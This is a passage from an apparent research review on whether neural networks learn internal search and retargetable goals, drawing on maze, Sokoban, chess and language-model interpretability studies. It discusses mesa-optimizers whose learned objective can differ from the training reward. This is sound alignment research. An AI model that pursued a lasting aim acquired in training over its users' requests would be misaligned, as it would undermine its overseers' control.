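Wentworth said he had in mind something close to the routine, though not literally A*. He expected the procedure to choose many of its subgoals within the search, as it calls itself on smaller problems. In his view, engineers should replace only the target of the outermost call and leave the inner calls alone. Shah accepted that a network could be built this way and saw no very strong reason why retargeting it would fail. He still expected real systems to rely mostly on skills tuned to their training, with search in a minor role.

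The argument from subgoals is weakest for the outermost call. Inner targets have to vary, but in a system trained for a single purpose the outermost target never does, so keeping it separate from everything else would do little to improve performance in training. Shah had asked a related question. If engineers could replace whatever chooses the targets with a fixed goal without badly impairing the system, why hadn't training already done so with reward as the goal?

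Shah also asked whether engineers who completely understood an adult's brain, and could edit it, would find it easy to retarget that person, and he expected that they would not. Wentworth expected that they basically could, because people accept new tasks all the time, as Benito does. He added that the edited person would be very unlike a normal human, pursuing one target single-mindedly, while he thought most people act largely out of habit. But Benito's tasks are weak evidence that retargeting a person would be easy, because he presumably took them on for reasons of his own and would have refused some others. The tasks therefore look like inner calls, and they don't show that anyone could replace his reasons.

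### Attempts to redirect small networks

Alexander Turner supervised an early experiment of this kind. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network with 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards that corner.

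About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels (grids of activations) that tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze and checked the network's most probable move at the squares where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide. The move changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. They then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The network often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. But they could not steer it everywhere, and it was harder to steer towards places far from its usual path to the corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the cheese worked better still.

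The team's blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, calls this "locally retargeting the search". The result is better evidence of retargeting than of search. The edit gives the network false information about where the cheese is, and a network that followed a rule for reaching cheese would respond to that just as a planner would. The mazes have no loops, so the network never had to choose between two direct routes to the same square. It was also more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for path length. Straight-line distance would not affect a planner that scored only the length of its path.

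Thomas Bush took Wentworth's proposal as the starting point for *Searching for Goals*. He and his collaborators trained a transformer with about 5 million weights to play Craftax, a game modelled on Minecraft in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. They hoped the varied tasks would encourage long-range reasoning. Simple probes accurately predicted the agent's likely goals from its activations, but probes that read the game's state directly did just as well, since the sensible next step is often obvious. They also tried to steer the agent using what the probes had learned, but this failed.

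Changing the weights worked better. The researchers trained copies of the agent further on single rewards, such as killing cows, and transferred the weights that had changed most into the original. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights made the original as good at the new task as the copy. Bush thinks this probably strengthened reflexes the agent already had, such as a tendency to mine coal when coal is near. Each goal seemed to have its own weights, and he found no common set that could be changed to give the agent any goal. He concluded that the agent has partly retargetable reflexes but no retargetable long-range reasoning. However, his probes were linear and could have missed a goal that the network stores in a more complicated form.

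Language models can store a map in such a form. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cross small grids written as text. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe correctly identified 39% of the cells from the model's activations, and a small neural network 76%. The researchers then copied in activations from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Doing this at any single layer they tested did not change the model's move in any of 456 runs. Copying every layer at once changed it, but that replaces nearly everything the model has computed at those positions and is much like giving it another grid. They found no single place where an engineer could put in a new goal.

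An edit can also change what a system does without changing its goal. In an exploratory test described in *ManipScope* (2026), researchers replaced a robot controller's internal representation of the near future with one from a run with a different target. The commands to the joints changed, but on average they moved only 0.56 millimetres towards the other target, a shift too small to distinguish from zero. A new instruction moved them 2.5 millimetres. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), edits made a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban take another route to the same goal.

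The clearest case of a replaceable goal comes from a model that writes code. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave the 32-billion-weight model Qwen-2.5-Coder lists of two to four small tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They identified 122 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another, whose output encodes the next task. When they copied that output from a Python program into a C++ program, the model wrote the same operation in C++ up to 96% of the time. In another test, they replaced what a wider set of 250 heads read from the task list with information from a different list, and the model wrote the next task from that list about 94% of the time. The model seems to reread its instructions as it goes instead of carrying one stored goal forward.

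This resembles Wentworth's procedure in that one goal, inserted at one place, leads to different code in different languages. But the prompt had already divided the work into tasks, and the model presumably knew how to program each of them. The results give no evidence that it compared several plans.

An agent can even be built to accept any goal and still not seem to search. The agents in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) received a goal as part of their input. They headed for places whose internal representation resembled the goal's, even when a shorter path led to the goal itself. When the researchers gave one room the opposite representation, the agents went around it. This looks more like moving toward whatever resembles the goal than comparing routes.

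### Search without a replaceable goal, and the reverse

Search and a replaceable goal can therefore occur separately.

| System | Compares alternatives | Accepts a new goal without retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Search robot | yes | yes |
| A* with learned shortcuts for one goal | yes | only with a great loss of skill |
| Missile that steers by formula | no | yes |
| Rule robot | no | no |

A network may still plan even if researchers find no retargetable search in it. An attempt to retarget Shah's all-A* design would fail, but the design plans at every step, so it would count as an agent under the criterion. Researchers may also be looking for the wrong thing. *Searching for Search* argues that nobody yet has a good general account of what search is, and that the possible algorithms are far more varied than the familiar examples.

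Finding such a procedure would make the criterion easier to apply, since an inspector could point to the part that plans. But it would settle less about the system as a whole, because a network could use the same procedure to plan a user's holiday and to pursue a lasting aim it acquired in training. Shah said he wouldn't call a system with a search routine a mesa-optimizer, because he couldn't see what its objective would be. On Wentworth's account, the objective is the target of the outermost call to the procedure, so an inspector would have to check whether that target comes from the user's request or from the weights.

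## Gains from extra thinking time as a sign of search

An inspector who can't find a search procedure inside a network can still test whether it performs better with more *inference-time compute*, the computation a system does in use, after training. A system that compares alternatives should choose better when it can compare more of them, while a fixed learned reaction doesn't improve with extra time. If the search robot can examine only two of its four routes, picked at random, it has a 50% chance of finding the quickest. With time to examine all four, it always finds the quickest, while the rule robot drives east however long it waits.

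### An exchange rate in Hex

The cleanest measurements come from a program whose search can be observed directly. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Every search tree had 64 positions during training. Jones then tested networks trained for the 9-by-9 board with trees of 1 to 512 positions. With the same weights, a network played substantially better with a larger tree, until the gains levelled off.

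More training could replace the larger tree. For every tenfold increase in training compute, the program needed only about a fifteenth of the runtime compute to play equally well. This held down to a tree with a single position. At that rate, cutting runtime compute by a factor of 512 takes about 200 times as much training. Jones had expected that improving play would take much less compute at runtime than in training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones later gave much the same explanation that Hubinger and colleagues had given for expecting learned search, which is that a search has to handle only the present case.

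Playing strength alone therefore doesn't show whether a program searches. A lightly trained network with a large search tree can have the same rating as a heavily trained network that doesn't search. The first will play worse if its search is turned off.

Gains from extra thinking time don't show that a program looks ahead. Jones noticed that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the games. The same ratio appears if each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. With two draws against one, each of the three numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the player with two draws wins two times in three. Jones regarded the similarity as a coincidence unless other games show it too. The imaginary players search in the crudest sense, since they generate options and keep the best, but they have no model of the game and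 don't predict anything.

### Language models with a reasoning budget

Most recent evidence concerns language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. These models run one forward pass for each *token* (a word or piece of a word), so longer reasoning uses more inference-time compute. OpenAI's o1 made the approach prominent in 2024. That same year, Snell and colleagues found that a smaller model can outperform a larger one on difficult problems if it uses its extra computation well, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts.

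Later experiments varied the budget in finer steps. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two models with 32 billion weights each on 60 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. The gain from another 500 tokens shrank as the budget grew, and accuracy fell after peaking at 12,000 tokens. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a method for one of those models that controls the length by cutting the reasoning off at the limit or adding the word "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop.

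Other tests found a similar levelling off. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 models and found that accuracy rises with computation up to a point, which depends on the task and comes sooner for easier problems. In *PetriBench* (2026), more reasoning generally raised a model's overall score, with diminishing returns, but this pattern did not hold for every question.

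*ReasonLab* (2026), which used multiple-choice questions, found a large gain when researchers switched reasoning on, but little further gain as they raised the reasoning budget. This was partly because the models left most of their budget unused. On the medium setting, they wrote an average of 590 to 1,611 reasoning tokens per question, or 7% to 20% of the budget. Raising a limit that a model never approaches doesn't test whether it can use more time.

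A system that searches can stop improving with more thinking time, as the search robot does after its fourth route. Its performance can also decline, because a planner with a flawed evaluator can choose worse plans when it considers more of them. If performance rises with thinking time, that shows the extra tokens help, but not how they help.

### What the extra text does

Extra thinking tokens can improve a model's answer whether or not it is searching. In the number game Countdown, players combine given numbers to reach a target. Given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, a model might calculate that 7 × 5 − 3 is 32, reject it as too high, and then find that 7 × 3 + 5 is 26. This is search, because the model generates and tests more than one candidate. If asked to multiply 4,738 by 2,916, the same model may write out 16 one-digit products and add them up. Stopping it halfway would ruin the answer,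 but it never considers an alternative. If asked for the capital of the country that contains Mozart's birthplace, writing "Salzburg, in Austria" may help it recall Vienna.

The clearest sign of search in a model's text is *backtracking*, which *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) defines as ending a line of reasoning early and returning to an earlier state. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) studied it by training small models from scratch on Countdown and Sudoku. Backtracking helped on some tasks and not others, depending on features such as the depth of the search tree. Training on detailed examples of backtracking also made the models wordy and tied them to the examples' search method. After reinforcement learning, however, models that could backtrack discovered new and efficient strategies. So a language model can learn to search in text, but frequent backtracking doesn't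 mean that it searches well.

A return to an earlier state is better evidence of search than the word "Wait", which the experimenter's program may have inserted. But it is still evidence about the text, which may not reflect the model's computation. *ReasonLab* raises the possibility that some models already do much of the computation without writing it out when they answer directly, so that switching reasoning on partly exposes this computation instead of adding to it. Its data fit this idea but don't establish it, since the researchers examined token counts and answers, not the content of the reasoning.

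### Gains without search

Suppose a network answers yes-or-no questions with a learned reaction that is right 60% of the time, and its errors are independent across tries. A majority vote is right 75% of the time over 11 tries and about 98% over 101. Accuracy rises with computation, although every try repeats the same learned reaction. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) treats sampling several answers as an implicit, shallow kind of backtracking, because it explores alternative branches. That is reasonable if something then checks the answers and keeps the best, but a vote only identifies the answer the network gives most often. So if the reaction were right 40% of the time, a vote over 101 tries would be right only about 2% of the time.

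Extra tokens can help even when they mean nothing. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small transformer on a puzzle called 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list have digits that sum to a multiple of 10 in every position. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify, since 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 are both 10. With 12 three-digit numbers, a network that had to answer at once got 66% right, close to guessing, while one that first produced a row of dots got 100%.

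The dots give the network more positions at which to compute. Pfau and colleagues describe a method in which the activations at each dot add up one pair of numbers, the next layer checks whether a third number completes the sum, and the final position collects the results. The network learned to do this only when its training also included written solutions that split the problem into independent parts. When it trained on dots alone, or with written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, it generally did no better than a network without dots.

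3SUM is a debatable false positive, because checking every pair for a third number that fits is a form of generating and testing, which Newell and Simon might have called search. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) provides a clearer example of a false positive. It uses problems such as finding 3da − 79 when ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21. Substitution gives the answer, 164, with no need to consider alternatives. Adding dots between question and answer still raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a large language model with no special training in using them, from 31% to 61%. Pfau and colleagues had noted that older models such as GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler.

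Brauer and colleagues also copied the stored activations at the dots from one problem into another with the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value. This changed the model's answer in 35% of cases, and in 6% the model gave the other problem's answer, so it was using what it had stored there. As the filler got longer, accuracy rose, levelled off and eventually fell. The accuracy curve for written reasoning on AIME has much the same shape, so an inspector can't use the shape to determine whether a model is searching.

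Written steps let a transformer carry a result from one forward pass back to the first layer of the next, but filler dots do not. Dots therefore allow more work in parallel but not a longer chain of dependent steps, which a search may need if each attempt depends on how the last one failed. Researchers can compare written reasoning with filler to see how much the content of the steps matters. On an easier puzzle about pairs of numbers, Pfau and colleagues' network scored 78.7% with no extra tokens, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with written steps. Filler provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so the content of the steps hardly mattered on that puzzle.

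### Search without gains

A system can also search without gaining anything from extra time. If AlphaZero's designers had fixed its search tree at 64 positions, it would still search on every move, but more time would not improve its play. The same would be true of a network that compares a few options within one forward pass. Researchers can give extra steps to a network that runs in a loop, as they have with networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban, but not to one with a fixed stack of layers.

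Some models loop without producing text, so the length of their written reasoning can't show how long they think. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked which of four answers such a model favoured at each step. In 32% of cases, the model favoured one answer for at least three steps and then settled on another. Accuracy was 34% higher in these cases than in the rest. The abandoned answer was the one most similar in meaning to the question 72% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, which suggests that the model was correcting a superficial first guess. This looks like a comparison of alternatives, though a system that slowly gathered evidence for one answer after another might produce the same pattern.

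Other systems have learned from the results of search, as AlphaZero's network does from its own search trees. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) does something similar with language models. It trains a model to backtrack, uses that ability to run a search, and then trains the model on the results to improve its quick answers. If extra time doesn't improve those quick answers, the model may not be searching when it gives them. But it may still choose as a searcher would, just as a table filled with a planner's choices would.

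### Devaluation and the two-step task

Psychologists have a similar problem with animals, and they solve it by changing the situation instead of the time available. The traditional test, explained in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015), is *outcome devaluation*. An animal learns to press two levers, each for a different flavour of food. The experimenters then spoil one flavour, for example by pairing it with illness away from the levers, and bring the animal back to the levers without delivering any food. An animal that predicts what each lever produces will avoid the lever for the spoiled food, while an animal acting from habit, having stored only how rewarding each lever has been, will press both as before.

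Animals often pass this test early in training but fail it after long training. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* used a gentler form of devaluation, in which mice could drink one flavour for 45 minutes before the test. Mice with limited training then pressed less for that flavour than they did after drinking a different one.

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, developed a test that researchers can repeat hundreds of times. A simple version could use two buttons and two rooms. Button A leads to the left room 70% of the time and to the right room otherwise, and button B does the reverse. In each room, the player makes another choice that may pay money, and the odds of winning change slowly. If a player presses A, lands in the right room despite the odds, and wins, someone following a habit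 will press A again because it paid, while a planner will switch to B because it leads to the right room more often.

| Last round | Habit | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual room, win | repeat | repeat |
| Unusual room, win | repeat | switch |
| Usual room, no win | switch | switch |
| Unusual room, no win | switch | repeat |

The 17 participants showed both patterns. In the model that best fitted their choices, the median weight was 61% on the habit-like values and 39% on the planner's.

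Akam and colleagues showed that a learner can pass the two-step task without planning. The rule "after a win in the left room or a loss in the right room, press A; otherwise press B" reproduces every entry in the planner's column, but it depends only on what has just happened and requires no prediction. A model-free learner can acquire it from experience. They also found that the original task hardly rewards planning. In simulations, a planner won 55.7% of rounds and a simple habit learner won 55.8%. With more predictable buttons and payoffs, the figures were 64.9% and 59.4%.

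*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a way to distinguish planning from following a fixed rule, which is to occasionally reverse which button usually leads to which room. A fixed rule that maps rooms to buttons then stops working, while a planner only has to update its model of the task. Tests of AI systems need the same precaution. *CogBench* (2024) gives language models the two-step task over 20 rounds with fixed odds of 70%, so a language model that had learned the rule from its training text could look like a planner.

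### Changed rewards and changed routes

Even devaluation can mistake stored predictions for planning. The *successor representation* stores, for each state s, how often the system expects to visit every other state s′ later on, with distant visits counting for less. If M(s, s′) is that number and R(s′) the reward in s′, the value of a state is

V(s) = Σ over s′ of M(s, s′) · R(s′).

Suppose a robot can leave a lobby through one of two doors. The left door leads through a hall to room X, which holds 10 parcels, and the right door leads through another hall to room Y, which holds 1. The robot has stored that it will visit X once if it takes the left door and Y once if it takes the right. It therefore values the left door at 10 and the right door at 1.

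If somebody swaps the parcels and tells the robot, it multiplies its stored visits by the new rewards, gets 1 for the left door and 10 for the right, and changes doors at once. Suppose instead that somebody swaps the passages but not the parcels, and shows the robot only the second half of each route, from hall to room. A planner would combine the new passages with the doors and go right. This robot's stored predictions for the lobby still have the left door leading to X, so it goes left and finds one parcel.

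| What the robot stores | After the parcels change | After the passages change |
|---|---|---|
| The total value of each door | wrong door | wrong door |
| The rooms that follow each door | right door | wrong door |
| A map of single steps, searched afresh | right door | right door |

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, ran this comparison on people. Participants learned sequences of states that ended in rewards, then learned about a change in the later part of the sequences without going back to the start. They adjusted their first choice better when the rewards changed than when the routes did. This suggests that people rely partly on stored predictions. A system that relied only on stored predictions would have failed completely when the routes changed, but the participants did not.

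The successor representation also lets a goal be replaced without much search. The robot accepts any new set of rewards without retraining and compares two doors by where they lead, but it never works out a route. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* describes how the learning rule that produces habits, when applied to predictions of future states, can also produce choices that seem model-based.

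Changing the route is therefore a more informative test of an AI system than changing the reward or allowing more thinking time. The roadworks on South Street were such a test. The test works best when the system learns about the change separately and must combine it with older knowledge. If the system could practise the whole changed route, it could store a new answer.

### Where the inside ends

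When a language model rejects 7 × 5 − 3 and tries 7 × 3 + 5, no single forward pass has to compare the two. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a system to search *internally*, so a strict reader could say that only the loop in which the model writes text and reads it back is searching, not the model itself.

On that reading, AlphaZero's network doesn't search either, since the tree is in ordinary code outside the network. People still say AlphaZero searches because they count the tree as part of the program. A language model's text similarly records which options the model has tried. The main difference is that programmers wrote AlphaZero's rules for extending and dropping a line of play, while the language model learned when to go back. This makes the written search more like the learned search that concerned Hubinger and his co-authors.

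A rule that counted hidden loops but not written ones would also let a developer turn an agent into a tool just by making it print its intermediate steps in English. It seems better to count everything that produces the final choice: the weights, the text, and any program that samples answers or feeds text back.

This wider boundary creates a problem when it includes a person. If a user reads each plan, crosses out the bad ones and asks for another, the user and model are searching together, but few people would say that the model alone is searching. Whether the model counts as searching depends on who rejects an option and who proposes the next. When a program adds "Wait" to a model's reasoning, the program prompts the model to continue, but the model still keeps or rejects its answer and proposes any alternative.

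## Planning found inside networks that play Sokoban and chess

When a language model reasons in text, anyone can read which options it tried. A network that plays a board game outputs only moves, so researchers have to examine its activations to find out whether it plans. They have studied two such networks in particular detail, one that solves the puzzle game Sokoban and one that chooses moves for the chess program Leela Chess Zero.

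### A box-pushing network with no world model

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse and onto marked targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and an eight-by-eight area to move in. A computer can generate as many new levels as needed, so a network can't rely on memorized solutions.

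In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning, without giving it a world model or a search procedure. The network, a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), stores a list of numbers for each square of the board. Each layer updates a square's numbers from those of nearby squares, using the same weights for every square. The version that later researchers studied has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. It also keeps its numbers between moves, so a calculation can continue over several moves.

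After a billion steps of training, this network solved 99% of unseen levels. Two other designs with planning built in, one of which simulates possible futures, solved 84% and 56%. But a plain image-processing network solved 92%, so a high score is weak evidence of planning.

Guez and colleagues tested for three kinds of behaviour they associated with planning: coping with new situations, learning from few examples, and making use of extra time. They chose not to define planning by a system's inner workings, because such a definition might exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. The network had trained on levels with four boxes, and its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. To give it extra time, the researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so that it processed the same picture repeatedly. Its success rate on medium-difficulty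 levels rose by about 5%.

An explicit tree search guided by a small DRC network solved 94% of the hardest levels in ten hours, while a larger DRC network solved 80% in under 48 minutes. None of these results shows how the DRC network works, since a system can do better with extra time without comparing anything.

### Reading a plan 50 steps ahead

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network, with about 1.3 million weights, and used probes to look for its future moves. Their best probe reads the activations at one square and predicts in which direction a box will next leave that square, if one ever does. It correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. For comparison, the median solution to an ordinary training level is 30 steps long.

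They then edited the activations so that the probe would read a different direction. The network pushed the box the new way in 49% of trials. The edits seemed less likely to work when the new direction would have trapped the box, so the researchers also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping it. By that measure, the edits succeeded 82.5% of the time. When the researchers stopped forcing a bad plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed it.

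This copy also gained from extra time. Standing still for six steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, while standing still for more than 16 brought a slight decline. During the extra steps, the plan the probe could read became longer and more accurate. In the levels that the network solved only with extra time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't get that time.

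Sometimes the network delays without being forced to, walking in a loop and returning to the same square without touching a box, although each step lowers its score by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues call this "pacing" and recorded 13,702 such loops on medium levels. They argue that the network learned to pace because pacing gives it more thinking time. Most loops begin in the first five steps, when a mistake can ruin the whole level. The plan is worse at the start of a loop than at the same step in other levels, but its accuracy then improves about 60% faster per step than it does elsewhere.

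Their interventions make the explanation more convincing. Forcing the network to stand still for the first six steps removed about three-quarters of the early loops. In another test, the researchers made the network stand still when it was about to pace, for as many steps as the pacing would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed, for 30 steps or more, the path it would have taken after pacing. They also trained versions with a smaller penalty for standing still than for walking, and those versions replaced much of their pacing with standing still.

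The plan therefore exists and affects what the network does, but a planner must also evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Thomas Bush and colleagues, sets this as one of three conditions, along with forming plans and acting on them. To check that the network forms plans, the researchers compared probes that read its activations with probes that saw only the board. The probes on the activations did far better, so they weren't simply working out the solution themselves.

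To check whether the network acts on its plans, researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the network takes the short route. The researchers edited its activations to mark the short route's squares as ones the player would never use, and to add a direction of movement onto the long route. With these edits in the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of trials, against 27.8% for random edits of similar size. In levels where the two routes were for a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

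The evidence for evaluation is weaker because it consists of examples. In one, the probe first shows an impossible direct route for a box, then shows a detour a few steps later. In others, the researchers made walls appear or disappear during a level, and the plan changed. They also examined the network at many points in its training and found that it reliably gained from extra time only once its activations contained a readable plan. This suggests that the extra time helps by improving the plan.

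### How a path grows

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a way to read the plan without a probe. They examined 96 of the numbers that the network stores for each square. Each number belongs to a different *channel*, which holds one number for every square on the board. A high value in a "box right" channel means that if a box is on that square, the player will push it to the right. They found that 59 of the channels describe the paths of boxes or of the player, 16 record the next move or objects such as targets, and 21 have no clear meaning.

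Single channels hold the plan, so the weights between them show how the network builds it. Suppose a box must move two squares down and two squares right to reach its target.

1. *Start.* Weights that respond to the picture of the board mark a few squares next to the box and next to the target as parts of a possible path.
2. *Extend.* Other weights copy each mark to the next square in the same direction, so the path grows forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Weaker weights add turns, so paths run straight where they can.
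3. *Prune.* Walls and other obstacles produce negative values in the path channels. The weights that extend paths also carry these negative values back along a path, which erases its last few steps and lets another path take over.
4. *Select.* If two paths leave a square in different directions, each weakens the other until only the stronger one remains.

The researchers tested the last step on a level where "down, then right" and "right, then down" were equally good. Both routes appeared in the activations at first, but the down-first route was slightly stronger and eliminated the other within about two steps. When the researchers deleted the weights connecting the two directions, both routes remained. Some moves have to wait, for instance when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. A separate group of long-term channels holds the second box's move until the first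 box has passed.

To test whether the path channels store the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what selected channels had kept from the previous step and had the network recompute them from the current board. Erasing all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference, since erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

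The researchers also used this understanding to help the network solve larger levels. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer walls. After they increased the weights that extend paths by a factor of 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level. The 2024 study had also adapted its network to larger boards, but that version failed on zigzag corridors once the board was 16 squares wide, however long it had to compute. A likely reason is that a long path fades before its two ends meet, which stronger weights would help prevent.

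Nobody knows what the 21 unlabelled channels do, but the loss of 10.5% shows that the channels outside the plan matter somewhat. The researchers say the network likely estimates its future reward by counting the active squares in the path channels. They analysed one network in detail and found the main parts of the mechanism in four others, which they had trained from different random starting weights.

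### Does the Sokoban network compare routes?

The two studies by Taufeeque and colleagues reach different conclusions about whether this is search. In 2024, they concluded, with low confidence, that it is not. They had found no sign that the network represents several plans at once or assigns them values. Extra time also did not help most on the levels where A* has to explore most. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* later found two routes in the activations at once, along with the weights used to choose between them. It concludes that the network is a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, and therefore that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist.

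That conclusion depends on what the network uses as a score. The obvious candidate is the strength of a path's activations, which rises near targets and falls near obstacles. It roughly reflects whether a route works but not how long it is, even though training penalized the network for every step. The network still usually chooses shorter routes because their two ends meet sooner. The researchers exploited this to make it choose the longer of two routes.

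Finding short routes in this way is compatible with search. Breadth-first search, a standard method, extends every route one step at a time and stops when one reaches the goal. That route is the shortest, even though the program never compares two lengths. The Sokoban network also extends several paths and keeps one that connects, so it arguably generates and compares alternatives in a simple way.

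Calling the network a mesa-optimizer is more doubtful, because the definition requires the system to represent its objective explicitly. The network's paths compete square by square, and the published account describes no step that adds up a score for a whole plan. When two routes are equally good, a bias in the weights determines which one the network takes. If path strength does count as an objective, it differs from the training reward, which is the kind of mismatch that worried Hubinger and his co-authors. The mismatch is harmless here because the network mostly takes short routes anyway.

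### Future moves in a chess network

The chess studies examine Leela's *policy network* without its usual tree search. The network has about 109 million weights and gives every legal move in a position a probability in one forward pass through 15 layers, with no loops. It is rated over 2,600 on Lichess. It learned to predict which moves a search had favoured, so it is an amortized player like the network that Ruoss and colleagues trained. It might recognize good moves by their appearance alone or work out what will follow.

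*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether the chess network Leela looks ahead, using puzzles that have a single winning line. It kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a smaller, weaker network did not, since those were more likely to require looking ahead. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and a white rook moves to h4 to give checkmate. The paper counts each player's turn as one move, so the checkmate is the third move.

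Leela keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. If it looks ahead in this puzzle, the activations at h4 should affect its decision to move the knight. The researchers tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a second version of the board with a small change, such as an extra piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied the activations at one square from the changed board into a run on the original board.

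The square of the third move was unusually important. Patching it in the tenth layer reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers also patched the other squares one at a time, except the square of the first move and the altered square, which naturally matter. Patching the most influential of these 61 squares would, on average, lower 50% only to about 37%.

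They also found out how the information travels. Leela has 360 attention heads, each with 4,096 entries that control how much information passes from one square to another. In one head, a single entry often carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting that entry to zero reduced the odds by at least as much as a fall from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 entries in that head to zero had a much smaller effect.

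Other heads follow a particular piece's movement pattern, such as the knight's jump. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads might carry information about what the rook could do from its new square. The researchers blocked only that information. In 60% of the puzzles used for this test, the odds of the right move fell by at least the same large amount. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect.

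A probe trained on Leela predicted the third move with 92% accuracy. A similar probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe could not have worked out the move by itself. The 92% applies to puzzles with one best line that Leela solves, where a probe is most likely to find the third move. The study doesn't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. The effects were also weaker in puzzles where the opponent didn't reply by moving to the square where the first piece had landed.

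*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) traced the look-ahead to later moves. Patching the square of the fifth move also affected the first move in most types of puzzle. The seventh move (the player's fourth) seems close to the limit, because a probe identified its square with low accuracy, though more accurately than a probe on an untrained network did.

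Cruz found that the attention head from the earlier study also carries information back from the fifth and seventh moves. Its response depends on the pattern of squares and is strongest when the opponent replies on the square where a piece has just landed and the player's next move goes to a different square. The same pattern holds at different points in the line, so Leela seems to have learned something more general than a separate trick for each move. But a sophisticated heuristic would also be expected to respond to patterns, and Cruz says the experiments cannot definitively show whether Leela is planning or matching patterns.

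### The right move, overridden

Even when look-ahead finds the winning move, Leela's policy network may play another. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, by Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek, shows this by feeding the activations after each layer into the network's output stage, which reveals the move it would play if the remaining layers added nothing. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final one. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles". In every one, the network found the rest of the winning line once the first move had been played for it.

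About 87% of the puzzles with forgotten moves involve a sacrifice, and the network chose a quiet move instead in 68% of them. Nearly half of the puzzles end in checkmate. To check whether the look-ahead had failed in these positions, the researchers repeated the tests that Jenner and colleagues had used. The square of the third move was again unusually important, the same attention entry carried information back from it, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy. In one puzzle, deleting that single entry cut the probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead was still supporting the right move, but other parts of the network outweighed it.

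The researchers think the cause is a learned preference for cautious play. They used the hand-written formulas of an old version of Stockfish to measure how strongly each layer favours moves that protect the network's own king or create threats. Early and middle layers favoured attack, while late layers moved towards defence. The researchers then altered the activations near the end of the network so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

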